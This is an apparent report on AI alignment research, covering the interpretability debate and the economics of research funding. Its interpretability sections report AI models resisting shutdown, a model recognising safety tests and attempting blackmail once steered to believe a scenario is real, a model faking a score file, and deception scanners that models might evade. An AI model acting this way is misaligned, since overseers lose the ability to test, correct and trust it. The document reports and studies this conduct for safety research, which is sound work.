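Sparse autoencoders did help people find things they hadn't thought to look for. Two researchers supervised by the team were studying why models invent facts, and found patterns that seemed to be active only for people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering with these patterns could make a model invent an answer instead of replying that it didn't know, or reply that it didn't know when it could have answered correctly. Google DeepMind therefore still regards the method as useful for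 discovery, but not useful enough to justify as much work as the field was putting into it.

That seems a reasonable verdict on sparse autoencoders. It is weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability in general, since there are other ways to break a network into parts and researchers haven't had long to develop any of them. The team accepts that more ambitious goals might still be achievable with time and investment.

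### Proxy tasks, baselines and two-week limits

Pragmatic researchers start from a goal that matters for future systems, which the team calls a North Star, and then choose a proxy task to stand in for it. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to find a current model that already does this and stop it. A proxy task is worth using only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the goal.

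Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gives two reasons for this in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The first is that researchers can very easily see what they hope to see inside a network, and an objective task guards against this. The second is that even a true finding may be useless, so the task also has to resemble something that matters.

Researchers should then try the simplest methods first. The team followed this rule when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over instructions both to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the instructions that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they stopped there without examining its internals.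 Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may be right for Gemini but wrong for other models.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that these comparisons will distort the field. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and projects that do it have to compete with methods that need fewer. The projects that survive will be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they explain anything. This is a fair warning about research meant to explain models. But if the goal is to stop a model deceiving people, a team that ignores a simpler method that works just as well is wasting its time.

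The team still sees a place for curiosity. It recommends that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, which they may extend once, and then look for a task on which to check what they found. Its own ambitious target for the period is two weeks. In one project, two researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its version from before that training. The models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The researchers guessed that the earlier version could already go back over its work but was bad at judging when to do so. To check, they had the earlier version write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

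A strict two-week limit would have ruled out some good work. One project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and its members explored this for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern that seemed to represent the character, which raised practical questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to trick. Google DeepMind admits that the project might have failed if it had started from a proxy task. It thinks looser rules suit Lindsey's team because the team has excellent judgement and early access to new models, which usually offer something interesting to find. If that is right, a time limit makes most sense for outside researchers working on models that many people have already studied.

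### The model that recognised its tests

Lindsey's team also produced the pragmatists' main example. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The tests could no longer show how it would behave when it believed the situation was real.

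Anthropic could have tried to write more convincing tests, but this is difficult when a model can recognise text written by another model. The team changed the model's internal state instead. It took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the internal numbers they produced:

v = h(test) − h(real)

The result, v, is a rough direction for "this is a test". The researchers subtracted it while the model worked through the scenarios, and misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The most effective v came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions of this kind.

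Besides awareness of tests, v might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case the researchers caused some of the 8 percent themselves. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it an important possibility to check. It also reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail. Those directions may have removed the words but left the awareness, or the directions that did lead to blackmail may have had some extra effect. The 8 percent is therefore good evidence that the original 0 was misleading, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

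The example supports the claim that researchers can do useful work on a model they barely understand. It gives less support to the rest of the pragmatic method, because the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not with an attempt to solve a proxy task. Google DeepMind's team also says that interpretability researchers were the best people for the job because they had learned to work with the insides of models. They learned this largely while pursuing the older aim, so a funder who had insisted on useful results from the start might have found nobody with those skills in 2025.

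### What deeper understanding might add

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares using pragmatic methods to looking for a bug by printing out a few values and guessing. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. With a debugger, which shows the state of the program at any point, the programmer often sees at once that several assumptions were wrong. Being able to inspect a model this way would matter most if the model were scheming, because it might behave just like an honest one in every test anyone thinks to run.

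Gao also expects the most capable future systems to differ greatly from current ones. Like Resolution's founders, he wants some warning before a method stops working, and he thinks getting that warning requires knowing why the method works.

One commenter on his post added that pragmatic methods may work only up to a point. Suppose a company scans each new version of a model for signs of deception and discards any version that shows them. The version it eventually keeps may be honest, or it may be deceptive in a way the scanner can't detect. Full understanding of the model might let the company correct the cause of the deception, and might be harder to evade. Nobody yet has such an understanding of a large model, but the problem with the scanner is real and gets worse the more a company relies on it.

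Gao argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers who think they have found the circuit for some behaviour can replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the model still performs the task. A well-known 2022 paper described the circuit that a small model used to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit contained over two dozen of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

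The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained new models specially to have simple circuits. His next target is a readable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. Gao sees this as plenty of room for the field to improve, but it also suggests that a full explanation of a modern system is far away.

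Another commenter doubted that the aim makes sense. They argued that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If ambitious researchers settle for answers that are much more reliable than today's but not certain, they start to sound like pragmatists. The same commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seem more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many people should work on each approach.

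### Can anyone foresee what research will be good for?

Christopher Potts of Stanford had answered several kinds of sceptic a few months earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). To those who think large networks are too complicated to explain, he replies that biologists study much messier systems that nobody designed, and aren't discouraged. To those who say interpretability never improves models, he replies that research on how models keep track of word order helped produce the designs that let them read very long texts. He admits that this is interpretability only in a broad sense. A definition that broad would include almost any careful study of a network.

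Potts concedes the most on safety, where he had no success story to offer. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's excessive flattery by changing its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would pay for a huge amount of behavioural testing now and a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when the tests stopped working. He published this in August 2025, shortly before testing of Sonnet 4.5 provided an example of this failure.

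David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defended research with no practical purpose. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives the example of Galileo, who built telescopes with glass from Murano, near Venice, where glassmakers had become experts in making spectacles by 1600. The Venetian senate doubled Galileo's salary because he could show it distant ships. He then looked at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, since people can now take apart a second example of something that thinks.

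A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he already cared whether the Earth moves and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and revised his post. Galileo's lenses also came from a trade that existed to sell spectacles, so the story shows practical work and curiosity depending on each other, but it is little help in deciding how to divide a budget between them.

The most sweeping criticism came from a commenter called Richard under the Google DeepMind post. He thought that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will be useful within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He complained that a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", meaning they looked for small reductions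 in risk and no longer tried to solve the problem.

Richard later regretted the word because it mixed two complaints. He thought some people had stopped trying to make models safer and were mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. Others were still trying to make models safer, but they worked as engineers looking for fixes, and he wanted more scientists looking for principles. He accepted that pragmatic interpretability was mostly engineering and more principled than much of the field, but he feared it would drift towards persuasion.

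A colleague named Rohin replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that together they could greatly reduce the risk. This is hard to dispute for most technology. The argument would fail if alignment had a central difficulty that small improvements could not solve even in combination, and the two disagreed about how likely that is. A third participant pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries them.

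Stories about curiosity-driven scientists such as Newton and Galileo leave out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Google DeepMind's team argues that the difficulty lies in knowing which ideas are great, not in persevering with them. The team agrees that some of the field should do undirected science, though its members disagree about how much. It believes researchers already do too much undirected science because they enjoy it, but is unsure whether too many work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular.

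### Reading words a model doesn't say

One striking result since the dispute began comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Neuroscientists have a theory that the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of those processes can use. Anthropic's researchers looked for something with a similar role in language models, but did not claim that the models have experiences.

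They began with representations that a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, explains their tool, the Jacobian lens. Let h be the model's internal numbers at one stage of its processing. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h would alter the numbers at the final stage, both for the current word and for later ones. They averaged the answer over a thousand texts:

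J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words that h makes the model more likely to produce at some point. The averaging separates what the model is generally ready to produce from what it happens to produce in one text.

The lists include steps that the model never writes down. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared on the list partway through. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment they replaced "France" with "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. When they removed the strongest of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step problems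 fell almost to zero.

Anthropic has already used the lens in safety work. Its researchers returned to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lists before the model had written anything. When the researchers turned off patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had never done before. Getting a similar result with a different tool makes the earlier finding more credible. It does not show whether the patterns represent awareness of a test or awareness of fiction, a doubt Google DeepMind's team had also raised.

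The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is another example. The model was supposed to improve a system's score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared on the lens's list as the model typed the false values. This was evidence about the model's intention, but anyone who read the record of its actions could have seen the false values. An audit would be more impressive if the lens exposed something that nobody could find by reading the record.

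*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an assessment by Nanda, who might have been expected to be sceptical. He reproduced the core results on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the evidence for a working memory inside models compelling. He expects the lens to be useful mostly for suggesting explanations for auditors to check, and expects it to sometimes miss important things and raise false alarms. He wants to try it on Gemini, and it takes little enough compute to use on the largest models.

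Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The researchers got the idea from a theory of consciousness, with no product in mind. But their tool is a fairly modest refinement of an older one, and they tested it on safety problems in the same paper. The work also falls well short of reverse-engineering the model. The workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and as Nanda points out, the lens finds what the model is storing but reveals little about how the model computed it. The result perhaps counts most against the view that researchers have to choose between understanding and usefulness.

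### A chosen task and an imposed one

The pragmatic argument gives less support to a near-term use requirement than it may seem to, because the team chooses its own proxy tasks and expects to change them. Its example of a bad task is one on which a lie detector could score excellently by recognising only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, while missing every serious deception. Researchers who notice this can pick another task the next day. But if their contract promises a lie detector with a certain score by a certain date, they have a strong reason to deliver the one they have.

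The tasks don't have to be useful to anyone. Google DeepMind accepts tasks that only test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. It distinguishes this from applied interpretability, in which the task is the goal, as when a company wants to detect misuse of its current product. DARPA asked for applied work when its Explainable AI programme sought explanations that soldiers or analysts could use, and investors in start-ups such as Goodfire are asking for it too.

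The team also allows more time than many funders would. It wants research to be useful within about ten years, though it particularly values work that could help within two to five. Its two-week limit is a reminder to stop and think, and a researcher who has found nothing by then loses two weeks of work but keeps their grant.

A funder in 2022 could have named test awareness as a problem but could not have specified a realistic task for a funding call. People had predicted test awareness for years, but according to Google DeepMind there was almost none to observe in real models before 2025. A funder who demanded a policy result would bring about what Richard feared, because the quickest way to meet the demand would be to produce alarming demonstrations for politicians. It would be more sensible to require researchers to say in advance what evidence would make them drop a project, and to let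 them choose that evidence.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The simplest test is whether the methods that work best on today's models still work best on later ones. If a direction derived from one pair of prompts still exposes hidden misbehaviour in models several generations after Sonnet 4.5, the pragmatists will have been right to prefer it. If later models hide their awareness of tests in ways that simple directions miss but detailed work on circuits can still find, Gao will have the better argument.

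Researchers could test part of this now. One way to extract a secret from a model is to write the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. Google DeepMind found this surprisingly effective. A commenter on its post expects smarter models to recognise the trick, and suggested teaching a current model about it to see whether methods that examine the model's internals hold up better. The team is wary of drawing broad lessons from specially prepared models, but accepts using them to test one narrow prediction.

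Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability could strengthen their case by explaining part of a large model that wasn't trained to be readable, then using the explanation to predict a failure that behavioural tests and simple probes had missed. A readable GPT-1 would be a good sign but less convincing, because GPT-1 wasn't capable enough to scheme. If their best explanations still cover only tiny models in five years, while simpler tools regularly find faults in the newest models, it will be hard to justify giving ambitious work more than a small share of the field's effort.

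Companies could also help by publishing the results of their audits, including those in which the tools found nothing. Anthropic has described cases in which the Jacobian lens showed something interesting, but outsiders can't yet tell how often auditors used it and learned nothing, or how often someone reading the transcript had already found the problem.

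## How funding terms change what researchers do

Researchers who set their own deadlines, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team does, can extend them when a project starts to look promising. If a funder sets the deadline, researchers may never start the project. Economists have studied this problem using theory, laboratory experiments and data on working scientists, mostly in medicine. Their results give some idea of how alignment research would change if it had to be useful in the near term.

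### A choice between two methods

One of the simplest models comes from Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*. A researcher works for two periods, and in each she chooses between a known method and a new one. Everyone knows how often the known method succeeds. The new method looks worse to begin with, but a single success would make it look better than the known one:

E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success]

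Here p₁ is the known method's chance of success and E[p₂] is the researcher's estimate of the new method's chance.

Suppose the known method works half the time. The new one is either very good, in which case it works 90 percent of the time, or poor, in which case it works 20 percent of the time. There is a 35 percent chance that it is very good. In the first period it therefore succeeds with probability

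0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.445

If the researcher tries it and fails, she should go back to the known method. If she succeeds, the new method is probably the very good kind, and her estimate of its chance rises to about 0.70. Over both periods she can expect

0.445 + 0.445 × 0.70 + 0.555 × 0.5 ≈ 1.03

successes, compared with 1.00 if she uses the known method twice. Trying the new method first is the better plan because failure costs her only one period, while success improves the next one too. But a funder who judges her after the first period will compare 0.445 with 0.5 and forbid it. The funder could know all the probabilities and still make this mistake, simply by looking too early.

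The advantage is small here because she has only one period left in which to use what she learns. Over ten periods, if she tries the new method once and then settles on whichever looks better, she can expect about 5.7 successes instead of 5. Manso's general condition for trying the new method first in the two-period case is

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁d / (1 + d), where d = E[p₂ | success] − p₁

In the example, d is about 0.196 and the right-hand side is about 0.418, so the researcher should accept a chance of success in the first period up to eight percentage points below the known method's. Manso adds that a team should accept more early losses than a single researcher, because every member can use a better method once one of them finds it.

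### Paying for something the funder can't see

A funder often can't tell which method a researcher is using, or how hard she is working. The pattern of her results gives some clues. These are the chances of each pattern in the example:

| First period, second period | Known method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 31% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 14% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 28% |
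| Failure, failure | 25% | 28% |

In Manso's paper, the best contract for encouraging new methods pays a researcher who succeeds and then fails less than one who fails and then succeeds, and even less than one who fails both times. This is partly because a success followed by a failure is nearly twice as likely from someone who stuck to the known method as from someone who tried a new one. Grant funders rarely pay for each success, but they can do something similar when they decide on renewals, by giving little weight to early failures and a lot to later results.

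The researcher has to believe that the funder will keep to this, so Manso considers a long-term commitment essential. He also considers quick feedback essential, so that the researcher knows when to give up on the new method. A funder can arrange frequent technical reviews without making the next payment depend on them.

Threatening to end a grant early discourages researchers from doing nothing, but it also encourages them to do what has worked before. Manso found that either effect can be larger, so it may be right to stop some projects early even when the funder wants new ideas.

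Later theory gives funders another reason to be strict. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) models a funder who can't observe researchers' ability or effort. Typically, the funder does best by getting less able researchers to stop experimenting earlier than is efficient. Offering them a longer contract would also attract more able researchers, and the funder would then have to pay those researchers more to do the work it wants from them. This problem is fairly severe for funders of alignment research, who often have to judge newcomers with short track records.

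### Lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the main prediction by asking people at a Harvard laboratory to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, price, colour and recipe from more than six million combinations. They had a letter from the previous manager, who described a fairly good strategy for the business district and admitted that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but lemonade that sold well in the business district sold badly there, so participants who moved had to change several other things before the move raised their profits.

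The experimenters assigned people at random to different pay schemes and recorded how many were selling at the school in the final round.

| Pay | Participants | At the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after 10 rounds if profits are too low | 71 | 45% |
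| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

The percentages in the last two rows cover only people who got past the tenth round.

Ordinary performance pay did worst, because people on it mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage risked nothing by experimenting, and many did, but less carefully. Only 55 percent of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those paid only for profits from the last ten rounds. The latter group also had the highest average profits over the whole game.

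Some people may have taken the pay scheme as a hint, because someone who earns nothing for ten rounds might guess that the experimenters want her to look around. Ederer and Manso checked this with another 70 people, who saw two of the schemes and rolled a die to determine which one they got. Sixty-nine percent of those who got the scheme that paid only for later rounds ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those on ordinary performance pay. The hint therefore can't explain most of the difference.

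A second experiment, with 30 people in Los Angeles, closely resembled the worked example. One imaginary mountain yielded gold half the time. Another, which cost slightly more to explore, had a 35 percent chance of always yielding gold and otherwise never yielded any. When participants earned a share of the gold from both periods, 9 of the 30 tried the uncertain mountain first, compared with 24 when they earned a share of the second period's gold only. On a fixed wage, 25 stayed at home.

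This experiment also measured how the patient contract affected the payer's expected profit. The contract raised it by about 5 percent when the uncertain mountain had a 35 percent chance of being good, but reduced it by about 21 percent when the chance was only 5 percent. Tolerating failure is therefore expensive if most of the new ideas are hopeless, so a funder has to form some opinion of the ideas before deciding how patient to be.

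The result on early stopping is more fragile because, as Ederer and Manso acknowledge, it depends on a profit threshold that participants could reach by following the old manager's advice. If participants could have reached it only by trying something new, the threat of early stopping might have encouraged them to explore. A funder's milestone could also encourage or discourage exploration, depending on whether a researcher can meet it with an established method.

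The experiments are good evidence that people avoid visible early failures when their pay depends on early results. They are weaker evidence about research careers, because most sessions took about an hour, participants learned their exact profits after every round, and the designers knew a better strategy existed. A larger test may help clarify whether people avoid early failures under these conditions. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered plans to repeat the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. They listed the study as still under way in March 2026. The planned groups are no larger than the original ones, so the replication could miss the effect by chance if it is smaller than first estimated.

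### Howard Hughes investigators

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists by comparing two funders of biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research funder, mostly pays for projects that applicants describe in advance, and they need results to win a renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, chooses people and lets them decide what to work on. It appointed the scientists in the study for five years at a time, its first review was fairly forgiving, and it gave those it dropped some money to wind down. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

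The economists compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with nearly 400 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to scientists in the comparison group whose earlier records were most like those of the appointees, and then measured how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

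The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected based on the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. The subjects of their papers also changed more.

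The difference may reflect how the institute selects scientists rather than how it funds them. It tries to pick people who are about to do their best work, and its committees may notice promise that doesn't show up in a publication list. If they are good at this, the scientists they choose would have outperformed the comparison group on any kind of grant. The economists reply that if the committees had only spotted rising stars, those scientists should have produced more hits and fewer flops, whereas people who take bigger risks should have more of both.

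The rise in flops is only partly convincing evidence that the scientists tried new things. If total output rose by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, flops made up about the same share of their work as before, as they would if the scientists had simply published more of everything. The change in subjects is better evidence. The share of their papers that became hits also rose by roughly two-fifths, which extra volume can't explain.

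Howard Hughes scientists also had more money and could move it between projects more easily. A funder who gave the same sums through ordinary project grants might have seen part of the improvement. The study therefore supports combining money, freedom and patience for scientists who are already outstanding. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, or whether a newcomer with five secure years would do as well.

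### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The NIH also publishes calls for research on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to these calls to estimate how much expected funding it takes to change the direction of their work. It finds that even a marginal change of topic takes a substantial amount. A scientist who switches may have to learn new techniques and put aside half-finished work, and her reputation may count for less in the new area.

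Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious bid on a new topic would cost a scientist $40,000 in reading, trial experiments and delayed papers. If one applicant in ten wins, the grant must be worth at least

$40,000 ÷ 0.1 = $400,000

to her before she should apply. If half the applicants win, $80,000 is enough. The competition is also expensive for everyone else. With ten applicants like her, the group spends $400,000 of its own time to win a single grant. A funder can reduce this by asking for little at the first stage and leaving the expensive preparation to people who have a good chance, as UK AISI did with its short forms and its help for shortlisted applicants.

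Myers also found that the people who win grants from targeted calls tend to be more productive, and he thinks this may more than make up for the high switching costs. He grouped applications by disease institute, scientific review panel and year so that differences between fields or years would not distort the comparison.

If he is right, a funder who names a topic may get better researchers as well as more work on that topic. But the funder gains more than society does, because those researchers would otherwise have done something else valuable. An NIH call that draws a productive biologist from one disease to another helps patients overall only if the second disease was more neglected or easier to make progress on.

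### Do disease-oriented grants lead to more patents?

Funders that demand near-term use usually expect applied topics to produce more useful results. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat examined the links between NIH grants and patents over 27 years. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, but 30 percent produced articles that a patent later cited. A funder that counted only its own researchers' patents would miss most of the ways companies used the work.

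Disease-oriented grants were only slightly more likely than others to lead to patents, which is surprising. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), about 35 percent of the more disease-oriented grants did so, compared with 30 percent of the others. These figures must include patents that only cited the research, since just a tenth of grants produced patents of their own. If the two kinds of grant were otherwise alike, a funder who supported only disease-oriented work could expect about five more grants in every hundred to lead to a patent than a funder who supported only the other kind.

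This is evidence against the idea that basic research rarely leads to practical results. It is less useful for deciding who should choose the topics, because the comparison is based on what the research was about, not on who chose it. A biologist may choose to study a disease without a funder's encouragement, and a funder may call for basic research. A patent also doesn't prove that a treatment works, or that the company needed the article the patent cited.

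Even so, the small gap should make funders cautious about judging how useful research is from its title or abstract. If medical funders, who know which diseases they want to cure, gain so little from favouring work that mentions those diseases, alignment funders probably can't learn much from whether a proposal mentions deception.

### When private money replaces public money

Some effects depend on who is paying. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked the grants of individual researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, publications and later jobs. It found that when federal funding for a narrow field suddenly and temporarily fell, researchers in that field published less, and the lost publications tended to be of higher quality. The researchers also started fewer high-tech companies, but they patented more.

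Patents give the misleading impression that the cuts helped. *The Color of Money* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Babina and colleagues, found that private money made up for the fall in the federal share of researchers' funding and had the opposite effects to federal money. Researchers with a larger federal share were more likely to start a high-tech company or stay in academia, and less likely to join an established firm. The economists think the main reason is that private funders want to own the results. A company that pays for a discovery has good reason to patent it, whereas a public funder usually prefers to see it published.

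Besides changing who pays for research, a sudden cut can interrupt experiments and break up a research group, so the private funders' terms may not account for all of the lost publications. But disruption alone wouldn't explain why patents went up.

In alignment, this evidence applies mainly to company money. Coefficient Giving is also private, but it has no product to protect and no use for a patent. Goodfire's investors and the AI companies are much more like the firms in the study. An AI company can also keep a method secret, and a patent count would then miss it. If a company and a philanthropic donor each fund a way to detect lying in models, other developers will probably find it easier to use the one the donor funded.

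### How far the results carry over to alignment

All of these studies counted something, such as cups of lemonade, citations or patents. Alignment research has no measure that most of its researchers accept, and this matters to Manso's argument.

In the worked example, the researcher sees at once whether the new method has worked. Suppose she learns nothing from the first period. She might as well then go back to the known method, and her total is 0.445 + 0.5 = 0.945 expected successes, which is worse than never having tried the new one. If instead she reads the result correctly with probability q, and switches back whenever she thinks she has failed, her chance of success in the second period is

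0.358 + 0.229q

This has to reach 0.555 for the new method to be worth trying, so she needs to be right about 86 percent of the time. If she has ten periods and sticks with her choice after the first, she needs to be right only about 65 percent of the time.

Patience is therefore less valuable in a field where people can't tell good results from bad ones, which weakens the case for long grants with few conditions. But poor measurement also weakens the case for judging researchers by early results. Manso cites the economist Bengt Holmström's argument that measures of innovative work are unusually noisy, so pay should depend on them less. A funder of alignment research who takes both points seriously would give longer grants and also fund better ways to find out what works, including the proxy tasks that interpretability researchers are arguing about.

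The problem is worse in some parts of the field than in others. Long grants are easiest to defend where researchers can find their own mistakes as they work, by checking a proof or testing an idea on a current model, even if nobody can yet say how important the final answer will be.

Citations would be a poor substitute for such tests. A highly cited biology paper has usually been useful to many laboratories with different aims. In a field as small as alignment, a paper can become highly cited because a few dozen people share an assumption, so a comparison like the Howard Hughes one could favour whichever approach is already fashionable. The institute could also choose among thousands of biologists with long publication records. Alignment funders often have to rely on their opinion of someone who has worked in the field for two years, so they should expect to choose wrongly more often.

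Bringing in outsiders is probably harder than Myers's findings suggest. The scientists he studied needed a lot of money to move to a slightly different topic within medicine, and a number theorist who takes up AI safety is moving much further. A small one-year grant is unlikely to tempt her unless she already wanted to leave number theory. Funders can pay more or commit for longer, but it may be cheaper to ask newcomers for work close to what they already do, as UK AISI did when it asked economists about incentives. MAISI's one-semester visits for mathematicians also keep the cost down.

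When a targeted call attracts people who already work on alignment, it takes them away from other alignment work, and a small field feels that loss more. The NIH can draw a few researchers to a new topic without a noticeable loss elsewhere. But if Goodfire's estimate is right, so few people work on interpretability full-time that a single large call could move a tenth of them. The rest of the field would then lose the more productive applicants Myers describes, so the funder would need to be fairly sure that its topic was worth moving them for.

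Alignment is a small field, so most researchers can hear about a better method within weeks of its discovery. This makes the benefit of one success large compared with the losses from several failures. Manso makes this point about teams, and it suggests that a funder should tolerate more failures than a researcher thinking only of her own career would risk. This depends on researchers sharing what they find. In a later laboratory experiment on groups, Ederer found that innovation was most successful when participants received a mix of individual and group rewards for long-term joint success. Grants that reward only a researcher's own papers give her less reason to tell others about a promising idea or write up a failed one.

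Alignment funders could test how grant length affects research directly, rather than relying on evidence from other settings such as biomedicine. A funder with more good applicants than money could choose applicants it rates about equally, randomly assign them two-year or five-year grants, and later ask reviewers who don't know the terms to assess the work. The reviewers would disagree about what counts as success, but their disagreements would affect both groups alike. With sixty grants, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, only a fairly large difference could be distinguished from chance. Several funders could get a clearer answer by running the same trial together.

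## What happened when governments demanded near-term use

Governments have several times told whole fields of researchers to show that their work would soon be useful. Other things usually changed in the same years, so it is hard to say exactly what effect each demand had. But these cases lasted much longer than the laboratory experiments, long enough to see what became of the research. Several of the best-documented cases concern AI.

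### ARPA and the Mansfield Amendment

In the 1960s most American AI research depended on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the agency's computing office, which opened in 1962, turned AI from a few small projects into a discipline. The office's first head, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, argued that the military needed AI to command its forces better. But he defined AI so broadly that researchers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford could mostly ignore immediate applications. A large MIT project on sharing one computer among many users spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

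In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which stopped the Defense Department from paying for research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Many Americans thought the military had too much influence over universities, so the amendment may have been meant more to limit that influence than to make research useful.

Some programme managers expected only to have to rewrite their project descriptions to emphasise applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. The amendment didn't last long, and ARPA's AI funding for the three main universities hardly fell. But researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. The computing office put most of its new money into "exploratory development", which is closer to practical use than basic research. Some basic computing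 research moved to the civilian National Science Foundation.

The amendment was short-lived and only one cause of this change. The general mood in Washington probably mattered more than the law's wording. In the same year, ARPA promoted Lawrence Roberts to run the computing office, and he gave AI its own budget line, which made AI spending easier for officials to question. The war was also squeezing research budgets. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, then pushed hard for applications. One programme manager remembered "tremendous pressure to produce stuff that looked like it had a short applications horizon".

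Part of the shift also made sense, because after a decade of basic research the office had ideas that were ready for a large trial. It would have had far fewer if Congress had demanded applications in 1962. One of these ideas was the computer network ARPANET, from which the internet later developed. Robert Kahn, who joined the agency in 1972, worked with Vinton Cerf on the protocols that still carry internet traffic.

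### The speech programme

Roberts began the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended a target of 1,000 words, spoken by a few people in a quiet room about a restricted subject. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with another five-year project.

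When the teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had specified the tests in detail at the start, so people disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. The agency ended the programme without the second five years. Licklider believed it had met its main objectives but had failed to produce "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

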